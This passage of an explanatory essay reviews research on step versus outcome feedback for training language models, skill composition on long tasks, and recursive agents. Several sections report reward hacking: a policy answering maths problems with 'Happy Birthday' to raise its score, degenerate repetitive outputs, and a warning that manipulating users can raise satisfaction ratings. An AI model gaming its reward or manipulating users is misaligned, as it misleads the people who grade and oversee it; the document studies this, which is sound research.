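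This could give the overseer some of the context that Byrnes says she lacks. It would also have the weakness that Barnes and Christiano found in debate, where neither side may be able to find the flaw in a long argument. The commenter argues that fooling a person about one step is still harder than fooling them about the result of several weeks' work. That seems plausible when a step is small, but a step such as "enter Portugal next year" would require the overseer to judge nearly the whole report at once. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly argues that a very powerful agent could still exploit approval feedback, but that training on one step at a time leaves it much less room to do so.

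## What have experiments comparing step feedback with answer feedback found?

Researchers have used mathematics for most direct comparisons of step feedback and outcome feedback, because a competent person can usually tell whether a step is correct and a program can check the final answer. Judging a step of a maths problem also takes much less foresight than judging a step of a product launch. In these experiments, step feedback has often led to sounder reasoning. Its effect on the share of correct answers varies far more, from a gain of ten percentage points to a collapse in training, depending on who or what grades the steps and how the trainer uses the grades.

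### Right answers from wrong steps

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind ran the first thorough comparison in 2022, using a 70-billion-parameter language model and GSM8K, a set of about 8,800 school maths problems. For step feedback, the model learned to imitate full solutions that people had written. For outcome feedback, it started from five worked examples, wrote 96 solutions to each problem, trained on the ones that reached the right answer, and repeated the process. In testing, each model attempted each problem 96 times and gave its most common answer.

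The step-trained model got 22.3% of the answers wrong and the outcome-trained model 23.5%, so they were about equally accurate. Among solutions with correct answers, annotators found at least one wrong step in 11.4% of the step-trained model's and 19.8% of the outcome-trained model's. In one problem, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time. The outcome-trained model correctly calculated six masks a day, then wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day", and still reached the correct total of 12 for two days.

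The exact error rates are uncertain because the annotators often disagreed. If we count only mistakes that both annotators marked, the rate was 4.8% for the step-trained model and 7.9% for the answer-trained model. If we count mistakes that either one marked, the rates were 18.0% and 31.7%. The step-trained model also needed much more human work, since a written solution is hundreds of tokens long and a final answer is at most four.

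Uesato and colleagues then used their two reward models, one trained on final answers and the other on human step labels, to choose among the 96 attempts. With attempts from the step-trained model, the two did almost equally well:

| Reward model learned from | Wrong answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human step labels | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The reward model trained on final answers had in effect learned to check steps. Its scores agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels used to train it just 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step was easier for it than working out the answer. Training the outcome-trained model on this reward model's scores instead of on answer checks reduced the share of right answers with a wrong step from 12.4% to 5.5%. They warn that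 reward models trained on final answers may not learn to check steps outside mathematics.

### Choosing the best of many solutions

A year later, *Let's Verify Step by Step*, by Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI, reported a much clearer advantage for step feedback. The researchers used a version of GPT-4 that had not undergone reinforcement learning, and MATH, a set of harder, competition-style problems. People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral. The researchers trained a process reward model on these labels and an outcome reward model on automatic checks of final answers.

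Both reward models were used only to choose among the solutions another model wrote, not to train it. With 1,860 attempts per problem, the process reward model chose a correct answer on 78.2% of the 500 test problems. On 234 questions from recent science and maths exams, with 100 attempts each, it was right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for taking the most common answer.

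This comparison wasn't entirely even, because the annotators had mostly labelled wrong solutions that looked convincing, while the outcome reward model learned from a random sample about ten times larger. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which their best process reward model did the labelling and every new reward model learned from the same solutions. Step labels still worked best, whatever the amount of data. Labelling a whole solution as sound only if every step was sound worked less well, and checking only the final answer worked worst.

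Step labels expose right answers that rest on bad reasoning, and they also show where a wrong solution went wrong. Lightman and colleagues think the second benefit explains most of their result. On hard problems nearly every attempt contains a mistake, so a reward model learns very little when one more attempt is marked wrong.

OpenAI announced these results in *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), which says the company trained a model "by rewarding each correct step of reasoning". The paper deliberately left reinforcement learning for later, although that wording suggests it. Its results are evidence that step labels help a model recognise good solutions, which is a different skill from writing them.

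### Why DeepSeek trained on answers

The Chinese company DeepSeek took the opposite course. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), Guo and colleagues describe R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning without first imitating worked solutions. According to a survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), R1-Zero's training used GRPO with fixed rules that checked the answer or ran the code, and checked whether the reasoning was in the required format.

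DeepSeek tried process reward models early in the project. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the company reported that it is hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. DeepSeek also reported that using a model to score steps "inevitably leads to reward hacking" and requires extra work to keep retraining the scorer.

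The first two reasons concern step feedback, and they would apply even more strongly to a market report than to a proof. The last concerns any grader that is a trained model. DeepSeek also avoided such graders for the final results of reasoning tasks, because it had found that the model being trained could exploit them in large-scale training. Its decision not to use step feedback is therefore weaker evidence against step grades that come from reliable automatic checks. The decision was also based on engineering experience, which is less informative than a controlled comparison.

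R1-Zero became good at reasoning, but its text was hard to read and mixed languages, especially English and Chinese. To make the finished model, R1, DeepSeek added thousands of conversational examples, a reward for keeping to one language, more imitation training, and a final round of reinforcement learning that also trained for helpfulness and harmlessness. R1 matched a version of OpenAI's o1 model on reasoning tasks. Because R1's training included much more than answer checks, this result shows how well a mixture of methods centred on them can work.

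Rewarding R1 for keeping to one language slightly lowered its performance, but DeepSeek kept the reward because people prefer readable text. A reward for correct answers alone would never have favoured this trade-off, which people chose and R1 learned through training.

### Adding step scores or taking the lowest

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, traced much of the reward hacking to a detail of how trainers use step scores. Reinforcement learning usually credits a step with its own score plus the scores of all later steps. They instead credited each step up to the worst one with the worst step's score, and gave later steps nothing. Suppose a model makes three plans and then three calculations, and the second calculation contains a mistake. Leaving out the baseline, the credit is:

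| Step | Score | Credit when adding | Credit with the lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First plan | 2 | 5.5 | −1 |
| Second plan | 2 | 3.5 | −1 |
| Third plan | 2 | 1.5 | −1 |
| First calculation | 1 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Second calculation | −1 | −1.5 | −1 |
| Third calculation | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

When the trainer adds the scores, planning becomes more likely and calculations become less likely, including the first, which was correct. Cheng and colleagues saw this in training, where the model learned to think about problems without solving them. When the trainer uses the lowest score instead, all the steps leading to the mistake share the penalty, much as they would if the trainer checked only the answer.

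They tested both rules with a process reward model trained on OpenAI's human labels and about 8,000 problems from MATH. Before training, the policy, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, averaged 39.5% on five sets of competition-style problems. When they added the scores, training collapsed after 25 updates, and the average fell to about 30%. When they used a smooth version of the lowest-score rule, the average rose to 49.3%, compared with 48.3% for training on answer checks alone. On one of the sets, step feedback reached the same accuracy as answer checks in about 30% as many updates.

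Combining lowest-score training with answer checks on a tenth of the problems gave the best average, 53.3%. For this model, nearly all of the advantage came from one set, AMC23, where the combination scored 82.5% and each kind of feedback alone scored 60%. On the other four sets, all three methods averaged between 45.3% and 46.0%. The combination also had the highest average with two other Qwen models, so the benefit probably isn't just luck on AMC23.

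The lowest-score rule only delayed reward hacking. After 270 updates, the policy trained on step scores alone began answering maths problems with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing, and its reward went up. Cheng and colleagues explain that their reward model reads from left to right, so it scores a harmless phrase before it is clear that no solution will follow. The rule also encourages short answers, because adding a step can lower the lowest score but never raise it. In the example above, stopping after the plans would earn 2, more than a flawless solution whose weakest step scored 1.

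Answer checks on a tenth of the problems prevented this kind of hacking, but not every kind. In another run, with the step rewards doubled, the policy began to produce long, repetitive solutions that still passed the answer check, and training collapsed within five updates. A person who glanced at either kind of output would have seen that something was wrong, but neither the step scorer nor the answer checker assessed the output as a whole.

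When step scores are only used to choose among finished solutions, the rule for combining them makes little difference. Lightman and colleagues got 78.2% by multiplying the probabilities that each step was correct, and 77.6% by taking the lowest probability. Multiplying slightly disadvantages longer solutions, because each extra step lowers the product a little.

### Step rewards in small models

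In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) compared five mixtures of step and outcome rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on GSM8K with GRPO. A program compared the numbers in the model's steps with those in a reference solution, and the step reward was the fraction that matched, with a penalty for solutions much longer than the reference. For three of the mixtures and the original model, Palandye and colleagues also checked the reasoning on 45 of the test questions for contradictions and unsupported jumps.

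| Reward | Right answers | Valid reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 33.1% | 56% |
| Steps only | 63.7% | 22% |
| 90% steps, 10% answer | 61.1% | 60% |
| 50% steps, 50% answer | 57.4% | not assessed |
| 10% steps, 90% answer | 49.3% | not assessed |
| Answer only | 53.8% | 40% |

The model trained only on steps gave the most correct answers but had the least valid reasoning. Its solutions were long and sometimes repeated steps or digressed before returning to the calculation. GPT-4o, which classified the errors, often found contradictions in the solutions. Palandye and colleagues suggest that step rewards can encourage reasoning that is plausible at each point but inconsistent overall. This would be direct evidence that good parts don't make a good whole. Giving the answer a weight of just 10% came with much more valid reasoning.

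The evidence for this is weak, though. Valid reasoning in 22% and 40% of 45 solutions means 10 and 18 solutions, a difference that could be chance. The difference between 10 and the 90/10 mixture's 27 is less likely to be chance, but each figure comes from a single training run. The paper's abstract also says that step-only training produced more valid reasoning, which contradicts the paper's measurements. On the same 45 questions, the step-trained model had a smaller share of matching steps than the original model (64% against 79%), which is odd because it was rewarded for matching steps.

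The step-only reward also included some outcome feedback, because the last calculation in a reference solution usually gives the final answer. And because the training used GRPO, the step grades only helped to rank whole solutions rather than reward individual steps.

Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, got a more encouraging result by adding step rewards to outcome rewards. They first taught models to write their reasoning in a fixed format so that a program could find and check each claim. For Qwen3-0.6B on GSM8K, adding step rewards barely changed the share of right answers (76.0% with outcome rewards alone, 76.3% with both), but it raised the share of correct arithmetic claims from 65.8% to 90.5%. The share of solutions whose final answer agreed with the model's own reasoning rose from 62.1% to 88.9%.

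Their main experiments used chess, which is closer to a decision between options. The model had to analyse three candidate moves, estimate the chance of winning after each, and choose one. A chess engine supplied the correct evaluations. One 8-billion-parameter model chose the best move about 54% of the time, whether it was trained on outcomes alone or with step rewards. But after training on outcomes alone, it chose the move it had rated highest in only 31% of positions, compared with 98% before reinforcement learning and 98.5% with step rewards. This is like a market report that recommends entering Portugal after concluding that the company would lose money there. Another model trained on outcomes often analysed the same move more than once instead of comparing three.

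These measures largely overlap with what the step rewards reinforced, so some improvement is unsurprising. Language-model judges also preferred the reasoning of models trained with step rewards when accuracy was about equal. In that comparison, however, the models trained only on outcomes hadn't learned the fixed format first, which alone may have made their reasoning look worse.

Kim and colleagues also let the weights of the step rewards change during training. If a skill's recent average reward is μ, its weight is proportional to exp((1 − μ)/T), where T controls how strongly the weights differ. With T = 0.5, skills averaging 0.9 and 0.4 get weights of 27% and 73%. This shifts training towards the model's weakest skills, which helped with the hardest chess skills. Holistic judgment, however, requires weighing skills by their importance to the decision, and a skill can be difficult without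 being important.

### Step scores learned from answers

In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) tried to get step scores without paying anyone to label steps. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie's theorem had suggested that results can, in principle, contain enough information for this. The method assumes that a solution is wrong if any step is wrong. After each step, a reward model estimates the probability that the solution so far contains a mistake. The method combines these estimates into one prediction about the whole solution and trains the reward model so that this prediction matches whether the final answer was right.

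Taking the highest estimate would fit the assumption exactly, but in trials this trained the reward model to give useful estimates only at the last step. Jia, Fang and colleagues therefore use a weighted average in which higher estimates count for more. For estimates of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, the plain average is 0.37, the highest is 0.9, and the weighted average at their usual setting is 0.52. Because every step gets some weight, the reward model has to make sensible estimates throughout.

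They tested it on ProcessBench, where a model must find the first mistake in a solution or recognise that there isn't one. The score combines accuracy on faulty and correct solutions, so a model can't do well by approving everything. Their 7-billion-parameter reward model averaged 40.2, compared with 38.1 for the next best method they trained the same way. When it chose among solutions by three other models, 55.2% of its choices were right, compared with 54.2% for the runner-up. They didn't use the reward model's scores for reinforcement learning, and they name reward hacking as an obstacle.

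Human labels still seem to help considerably. The reward model that Cheng and colleagues trained on them scored 57.5 on ProcessBench, though it started from a slightly different model and was trained on different problems. Jia, Fang and colleagues labelled each solution as right only if people had approved its steps, and their method came close to a reward model trained on the step labels. Part of the gap may therefore come from right answers reached by bad reasoning.

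Developers could also ask an ordinary language model to find the mistakes. Jia, Fang and colleagues list scores from 5.1 to 32.6 for five such judges, all 2024 models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Because these models are small and date from 2024, their scores are weak evidence of how well the best current judges perform. They do show that a model can write plausible comments on a solution and still fail to locate the error. Palandye and colleagues warn that GPT-4o's labels in their study may not match human judgments, and Uesato and colleagues' annotators disagreed often enough that human labels need checking too.

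### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Source of step feedback | Use | Right answers with step feedback | Right answers with outcome feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues | Written solutions | Imitation | 77.7% | 76.5% |
| *Let's Verify Step by Step* | Human labels | Choosing among attempts | 72.9% | 63.8% |
| Cheng and colleagues | Reward model trained on human labels | Reinforcement learning | 49.3% | 48.3% |
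| Palandye and colleagues | Match with a reference solution | Reinforcement learning | 63.7% | 53.8% |
| Kim and colleagues | Automatic checks, plus the answer | Reinforcement learning | 76.3% | 76.0% |

The tests differ in difficulty, so only the two percentages within a row are comparable. Lightman and colleagues attribute their disagreement with Uesato and colleagues to the number of labels. Uesato and colleagues trained their process reward model on 1,560 labelled solutions, while Lightman and colleagues used 75,000. In the OpenAI data, training on a few step labels works about as well as training on many answer labels, and it works better as the number of step labels grows.

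A more important difference is whether the reward model is used to choose solutions or to train the model that writes them. A reward model used only for choosing can pick a bad solution if one is among the attempts, and OpenAI's outcome reward model did get slightly worse on the easiest problems as the number of attempts grew. But a fixed model will almost never answer a maths problem with "Happy Birthday", whereas reinforcement learning can make such an answer common once it has earned a high score. A grader that is good enough for choosing may therefore be too unreliable for training, which helps explain why OpenAI succeeded and DeepSeek failed.

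The large gain that Palandye and colleagues report may have more to do with how often the model received a useful signal. Their model made only five attempts per problem, and a weak model will often get all five wrong. When that happens, outcome rewards give GRPO no training signal, while partial credit for matching steps still separates better attempts from worse ones. Kim and colleagues' model reached 76% with outcome rewards alone, so it probably needed partial credit less. Neither paper tests this explanation.

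The studies also use different definitions of good reasoning. Kim and colleagues' program checks whether arithmetic claims are true, and a solution can pass that check while answering the wrong question. In one of Palandye and colleagues' examples, James needs crepe paper for a rectangle 20 feet long and 15 feet wide. The problem called for the perimeter, 70 feet, but some models calculated the area instead, correctly multiplying to get 300 square feet. Human annotators would be more likely than the program to catch this mistake, but they are slower and less consistent.

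### Judgment when the goal is fixed

Mathematics is a good test of coherence, meaning whether the steps support each other and the conclusion. A system that can't keep a short calculation consistent probably won't keep a long report consistent. But a maths problem states the goal and everything needed to reach it, so it doesn't test whether the solver can discover an unstated need, such as the client's need for a mechanic.

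The standard rule for grading steps, which is to judge the whole by its weakest step, also doesn't account for how much each part matters. The rule makes sense for a proof, where one false step can ruin the conclusion. But in the market report, a wrong price for one rival's bike lock shouldn't count as much as overlooking a fourteen-month certification process. An agent trained to avoid its worst mistake, whatever that mistake affects, wouldn't learn the difference.

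A model also learns little from these labels about recovering from a mistake. OpenAI's annotators mostly stopped at the first wrong step, and Uesato and colleagues counted every step after the first major mistake as wrong. A solution that later corrected its mistake would therefore get no credit for the correction. Jia, Fang and colleagues start from the same rule, although they describe a way to adapt it to reasoning that backtracks.

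A solution can stall even when each step seems acceptable, as often happened in OpenAI's early labelling. At first, annotators graded several possible next steps, and the solution continued from one they had marked positive, or neutral if there were no positive ones. This often produced an endless series of reasonable statements that made very slow progress. The researchers then switched to having people label complete solutions.

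The mathematics experiments most directly test a system's ability to recognise when an answer isn't good enough to give. Uesato and colleagues let their system decline the 30% of problems on which its reward model was least confident. Its error rate on the remaining problems fell from 14.1% to 2.7%, about a fivefold reduction, compared with about a threefold reduction for the system trained only on final answers. Checking steps may therefore help a system recognise weak work. But the researchers chose how many problems it could decline, and there was no penalty for declining, whereas the bike company would have to weigh the harm of having no recommendation against the risk of a bad one.

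Uesato and colleagues expect step and outcome feedback to differ more in other fields than in math. Incorrect algebra rarely leads to the right answer, but manipulating users can raise their satisfaction ratings. In the market report, an unsupported sales forecast might make the recommendation more persuasive to the manager who grades it.

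## Do skills trained separately combine on longer tasks?

Even a low error rate adds up over a long task, as in the earlier example of all-or-nothing rewards. If each of 20 steps succeeds 95% of the time and errors are independent, an agent gets everything right with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. So an agent that scored well on separate searching, calculating and drafting exercises may still fail on most full reports, because each report has more steps that can go wrong.

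If it succeeds on only 15% of reports, it may lack a further skill that the separate exercises never called for, such as keeping track of earlier results and using the right one at the right point. But other causes can produce the same shortfall:

- The 95% may be an average that hides one impossible step. An agent that always gets 19 steps right and never gets the twentieth averages 95% and never succeeds.
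- The steps may be harder inside the long task, for example because an earlier step produces a badly laid-out table.
- The agent may run out of space for its answer, or the grader may fail to find the answer in a long response.

A researcher can check the steps themselves by giving the agent the correct earlier results and testing each step alone. The researcher can also give the agent 20 unrelated problems in one prompt. If the agent does badly on those too, the problem is probably the length of the task rather than combining skills. A result above 36% doesn't prove skill at combining either, since errors may cluster in a few bad attempts, or the agent may catch and fix some of them.

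### Nested functions

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether combining skills is a separate skill. They used 25 functions that change a string of letters, for example by removing its vowels or reversing it, and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. The model, Llama-3.1-8B, first learned each function by imitating correct answers that it had written while it could see the definitions. Yuan and colleagues then hid the definitions and trained it further on single functions, on nested pairs such as func_2(func_16(x)), or on a mixture. The test problems used functions that the model had learned in the first stage but hadn't practised in the second.

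| Second stage of training | Two nested functions | Three nested functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | below 25% | near 0% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |
| Imitating its own correct answers on pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% |

Reinforcement learning on pairs of nested functions raised the model's accuracy on four nested functions from about 1% to 15%, although it had never trained on more than two.

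The model that practised single functions got about 90% of them right. If its errors were independent, it would have solved 81% of pairs and 73% of three-function problems, but it did far worse. Harder steps can't explain most of the gap. Yuan and colleagues had another model classify the mistakes on three-function problems, and it attributed more than half to ignoring the nesting altogether, for example by analysing just one function. After reinforcement learning on pairs, the model stopped doing this, and most of its remaining failures came from getting a single function wrong.

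The skill carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A model that had learned the basics of Countdown solved about 17% of three-number puzzles. It solved about 20% after reinforcement learning on single string functions, and 35% after reinforcement learning that included pairs of them. A model with the string training but without the Countdown basics failed completely. Countdown comes slightly closer to testing judgment than nested functions do, because the player has to choose which operations to use. But the goal is still exact, and anyone can check whether an expression reaches it.

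In all the reinforcement learning runs, the reward depended only on the final string. The runs differed in whether the model practised on parts of tasks or on whole tasks. The results therefore count against training on parts in isolation, but they provide little evidence about grading the steps of a longer task, where the model still encounters the connections between steps.

### Chained maths problems

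Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *h1*, built long tasks by chaining short GSM8K problems so that each answer feeds into the next problem. In one chain, Weng babysits for 50 minutes at $12 an hour and earns $10. Betty wants a wallet that costs ten times that amount. She has half the money and receives $45 from relatives, so she needs another $5. James writes a letter with that many pages to each of two friends twice a week, or 1,040 pages a year. The model sees the whole chain at once and earns a reward only if the final number is right.

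Qwen-2.5-3B, a small model, was trained on single problems, then on chains of two, and so on up to five. This training was compared with three other ways of using the same amount of computation. The top row below shows the success expected of the model before this training if its errors were independent, and the other rows show measured success.

| Training | 1 problem | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
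| None (predicted) | 82.8% | 68.5% | 56.7% | 38.9% | 22.1% |
| None | 82.8% | 35.1% | 20.1% | 3.6% | 0.0% |
| Single problems only | 86.8% | 37.1% | 21.4% | 3.9% | 0.0% |
| All lengths mixed | 82.8% | 12.7% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Chains of five only | 82.7% | 43.4% | 20.4% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Gradually longer chains | 86.0% | 58.5% | 36.4% | 9.8% | 2.2% |

Dividing measured success by predicted success shows roughly how much accuracy the model loses when it has to combine problems. For two problems, the ratio was 0.51 before training, 0.49 after training on single problems, and 0.79 after training on gradually longer chains. The chains evidently taught the model something that single problems didn't, but the ratio doesn't show what. The model may have learned to keep track of its answers, or to cope with the odd quantities that chaining produces, such as an 87-page letter to a friend. Even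 after the full training, the model solved only 9.8% of five-problem chains, compared with the 47% predicted if errors were independent.

Length has to increase gradually so that some attempts earn a reward. Before training, the model solved 6.7% of four-problem chains. After practising on chains of up to three, it solved 15.6%, so it began the next stage with more successes to learn from. Motwani and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model, training at full length from the start needs a number of attempts per update that grows exponentially with length. With gradual lengthening, the number grows only in proportion to length, and rewards for each correct step would achieve the same. The proof assumes that the model doesn't forget earlier stages. (The run with mixed lengths deserves less weight, because it left the model much worse at two-problem chains than before, which suggests that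 the training itself went wrong.)

The training also helped on some very different tasks. Accuracy on logic puzzles rose from 22.9% to 47.1%, whereas ordinary training on single problems lowered it to 12.4%. On AIME 2024, a maths contest for strong school students, accuracy rose from 5.1% to 10.5%, compared with 6.9% after training on single problems. On geometry it fell slightly. The model mostly got better at carrying a calculation through to the end. The chain specifies which problem comes next and which number to use in it, so the model never has to decide which details are relevant.

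### Replications, failures and larger models

In other studies, too, practice on the parts mostly wasn't enough. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that had mastered two maths skills separately usually failed when a problem required both. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) removed a third of the skills from reinforcement learning. Putting them back one at a time didn't help much with deeper combinations, but putting them back inside combinations did.

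*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on operations on data structures (ways of organising items in a computer), such as inserting a number into a sorted tree. Training on single operations improved performance on sequences of them only a little, while training on sequences improved performance on sequences and largely preserved or improved it on single operations. The gap was widest on a task that involved working out several branches and merging them. Every model was nearly perfect at the single operations, but the score of the model trained only on those soon fell to almost zero on the branching task as problems got longer.

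Their explanation is partly about coverage. If merges make up one in a thousand of the situations in a model's training, the model could fail at every merge and still score 99.9%, but it would fail every long task that contained one. He and colleagues prove that the failure rate on a long task is at most the error rate on single operations multiplied by a coverage factor, which is at least the number of steps. With 20 steps and a 5% error rate, this limit is at least 100%, so it doesn't guarantee that the model will ever complete the long task. Transfer from whole tasks to single steps is easier because an agent that usually completes whole sequences must usually get the first step right.

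Other test problems described clinic appointments or space travel in ordinary language, so the model first had to identify which data structure the situation called for. Training on sequences helped only modestly with these problems. Real projects pose the same difficulty on a larger scale, because the client describes a situation without saying which skills to combine.

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can create the ability to combine skills or only extend it. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on arithmetic that wraps around at 11, as a clock does at 12, with arbitrary names for the numbers. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts extended the model's skill to those chains when it had first imitated solutions to two-part chains, but brought no improvement when it had imitated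 only unchained problems. They say this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result.

The two results may differ because the models had different success rates at the start. Yuan and colleagues began with pairs, which their model sometimes got right, while Krishnamurthy and colleagues went straight to longer chains. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) fits this explanation. On chains of four string functions, accuracy stayed below 3% with direct reinforcement learning. Preliminary training on combinations raised accuracy to about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50%.

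Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, are more pessimistic. Their models, with up to 32 billion parameters, wrote short programs that transform coloured grids. When a model had imitated only one-step programs, reinforcement learning never led it to produce a two-step program. Imitating two-step examples helped, but only if no single step could do the same job. For instance, flipping a grid vertically and then horizontally is the same as rotating it by 180 degrees, so that example doesn't require combining steps. An 8-billion-parameter model solved 18.3% of test problems after training on examples without such shortcuts, but only 0.6% after training on examples with them. The results come from a workshop poster, and Ma and Anand have not yet released the full paper.

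By contrast, *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* reports that a model trained only on basic symbol-rewriting steps learned to combine them into larger strategies when rewarded for its final answer. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) found that a simple right-or-wrong reward for the final output improved the ability to combine skills about as much as a more elaborate reward did.

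Larger models do much better even without special training. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of maths problems for training and tested models on chains of three:

| Model size (parameters) | Trained on ordinary problems | Trained with pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8 billion | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14 billion | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30 billion | 58.5% | 78.4% |

Training on pairs helped at every size. But judging by the left-hand column, the near-zero scores of small models on artificial tasks are a poor guide to what large models can do.

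Models can also get better at longer problems without getting better at combining skills. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) separate the two by looking at the structure of Countdown solutions. Their models could handle more numbers and unfamiliar structures, but learned balanced expressions before lopsided ones and remained unreliable on some of the lopsided ones.

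The result closest to judgment comes from a different experiment by Krishnamurthy and colleagues. Some types of their arithmetic problems are easier to solve forwards, and others backwards. One model learned both methods by imitation, with no guidance about when to use each. After reinforcement learning on harder problems, it nearly always chose the suitable method, and its accuracy rose from 47.0% to 95.7%. Models that had imitated only one method reached 58.3% at best. So a reward for the final answer taught the model which method suited a problem, without anyone grading the choice. But the model already knew both methods, and Krishnamurthy and colleagues didn't see it invent a new one.

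### Why models fail on long real tasks

METR wouldn't count a chain of GSM8K problems as a long task. According to *5 Hypotheses for Why Models Fail on Long Tasks*, a post that draws on its author's experience there, METR wants long tasks that nobody can trivially split into short ones. Ten short maths problems don't make one long problem. The post offers five explanations for why models fail on such tasks and asks for experiments to tell them apart. Each explanation suggests a test:

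| Possible cause | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Long tasks require more judgment or taste | The model succeeds once someone spells out the requirements and design choices |
| They require specialised knowledge | It succeeds once it has the missing know-how |
| More steps mean more chances for a random mistake | A fresh attempt from the point of failure usually works |
| The model's own long output is unfamiliar to it, or its mistakes lead to more mistakes | It does better when a short, accurate summary replaces its record of the work so far |
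| They require managing time and other resources | It succeeds when someone else sets the schedule and says when to change approach |

The post considers missing knowledge unlikely to explain the results on METR's tasks, because models seem to have good knowledge of the relevant fields. It accepts random mistakes as part of the explanation but warns against the simple calculation at the start of this section, since the measured failure rate falls as a task goes on. That could happen even if each task had a constant failure rate, because models would fail the hardest tasks early, leaving the easier ones to be measured later. Models also manage much longer tasks in some fields than in others, which a single error rate can't explain.

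Judgment and resource management matter most here. According to the post, models often stick with a failing approach instead of revising the plan. If the bike company's agent spent all day on shop prices after learning about the city tenders, better arithmetic wouldn't help. But one failed report wouldn't be enough to identify the cause, since the agent might have lost track of the tenders in its notes or never understood why they mattered.

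A longer time horizon isn't necessarily evidence of better judgment. If errors are independent and each step succeeds with probability p, an agent succeeds half the time on tasks of ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps. That is 69 steps when p is 99% and 693 when p is 99.9%. An agent that made a tenth as many careless mistakes could therefore handle tasks about ten times as long without getting any better at deciding what to do.

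### Learning on the job and choosing the work

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, argues that adding skills one at a time won't produce a system that can do a whole job. AI companies pay for training environments that teach models to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel, but people don't need to rehearse every program they might use. Patel describes a biologist who had to decide whether dots on her slides were macrophages, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that a model could easily be trained to do that. Patel argues that it wouldn't be worth building a training process for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for the next small task. Workers are valuable, he says, because they learn such things from experience and a few comments.

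Patel accepts that it makes sense to train common skills once and share them among all copies of a model. One commenter suggests that practice in enough varied environments could produce a general agent that works out new situations as it goes, taking notes. The Countdown result gives this some support, because practice at combining string functions helped with a different puzzle. It also supports Patel's view, because the practice didn't help a model that lacked the puzzle's basic skills. An agent that is good at combining skills would still have to learn how a particular laboratory's macrophages look, or how Portuguese cities buy bikes.

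The forum essay about the child who picks her own science project argues that agents learn from what they control. It applies this argument to taste, which it defines as the ability to judge whether long, uncertain projects will succeed. Its example is AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess. Training improved how AlphaZero evaluated positions, but it couldn't learn a new way to search through moves because its search procedure was fixed. A human player can start thinking in terms of king safety and change what she looks for. Language models can choose their own lines of reasoning, but during the longest phase of their training they only predict text that others wrote. The essay concludes that later reinforcement learning refines what they have already learned and can't add radically new points of view.

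Measured horizons have kept growing as models improve, even allowing for the uncertainty in METR's 11-hour figure for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is some evidence against the strongest versions of both arguments. METR's longer tasks involve building complex software or improving experiments over several rounds, and the post on long tasks says taste matters more in them. Models have improved at such work without the human-like on-the-job learning that Patel considers necessary.

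But METR supplies the task, and a program scores the result. The model doesn't have to learn an employer's habits over months or decide which project is worth doing. Patel also expected models' test results to become impressive faster than the models became useful. And we can't tell from a horizon's growth whether the improvement came from practice on parts, practice on whole projects or something else.

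Researchers could test the essay's claim about control more directly by letting one model choose its own research questions during training and giving a second model the same questions, with the same feedback on the results. They could then ask both models which of several new projects are worth pursuing. If the first model chose better, control over exploration would be a likely reason. If they chose equally well, experience of complete projects might be enough, even for a model that didn't pick them.

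## Can an agent learn to choose and judge its own subtasks?

In most experiments so far, the model worked on parts that were chosen for it. A program nested the functions, chained the maths problems or cut the novel into passages. If agents learn from what they control, as the forum essay on taste argues, this kind of training will teach them to execute but not to plan. Some newer methods let the agent write its own subtasks, hand them to other agents and combine the results. Training then adjusts those choices as well.

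A recursive agent hands subtasks to copies of itself. In the market report, the lead agent might start a copy to find rivals' prices, and that copy might start another for each rival. The tasks form a tree with the original task at its root, and an agent that starts another is called its parent. Each copy's context window (the text a model can take in at once) starts empty except for what its parent passes on. Every agent in the tree is the same model, so that model has to split tasks, solve them, check the results and combine them.

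### A bonus for successful children

Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Agent Optimization*, train all the agents in the tree together. Their method, RAO for short, gives each agent the reward

R = s + λ × (average success of its immediate children)

where s is the agent's success at its own task, from 0 to 1, and λ sets the size of the bonus for delegating. An agent without children gets no bonus. In the crafting game described below, a program checks whether each subtask succeeded. On the other two benchmarks, a language model judges the subagents' work.

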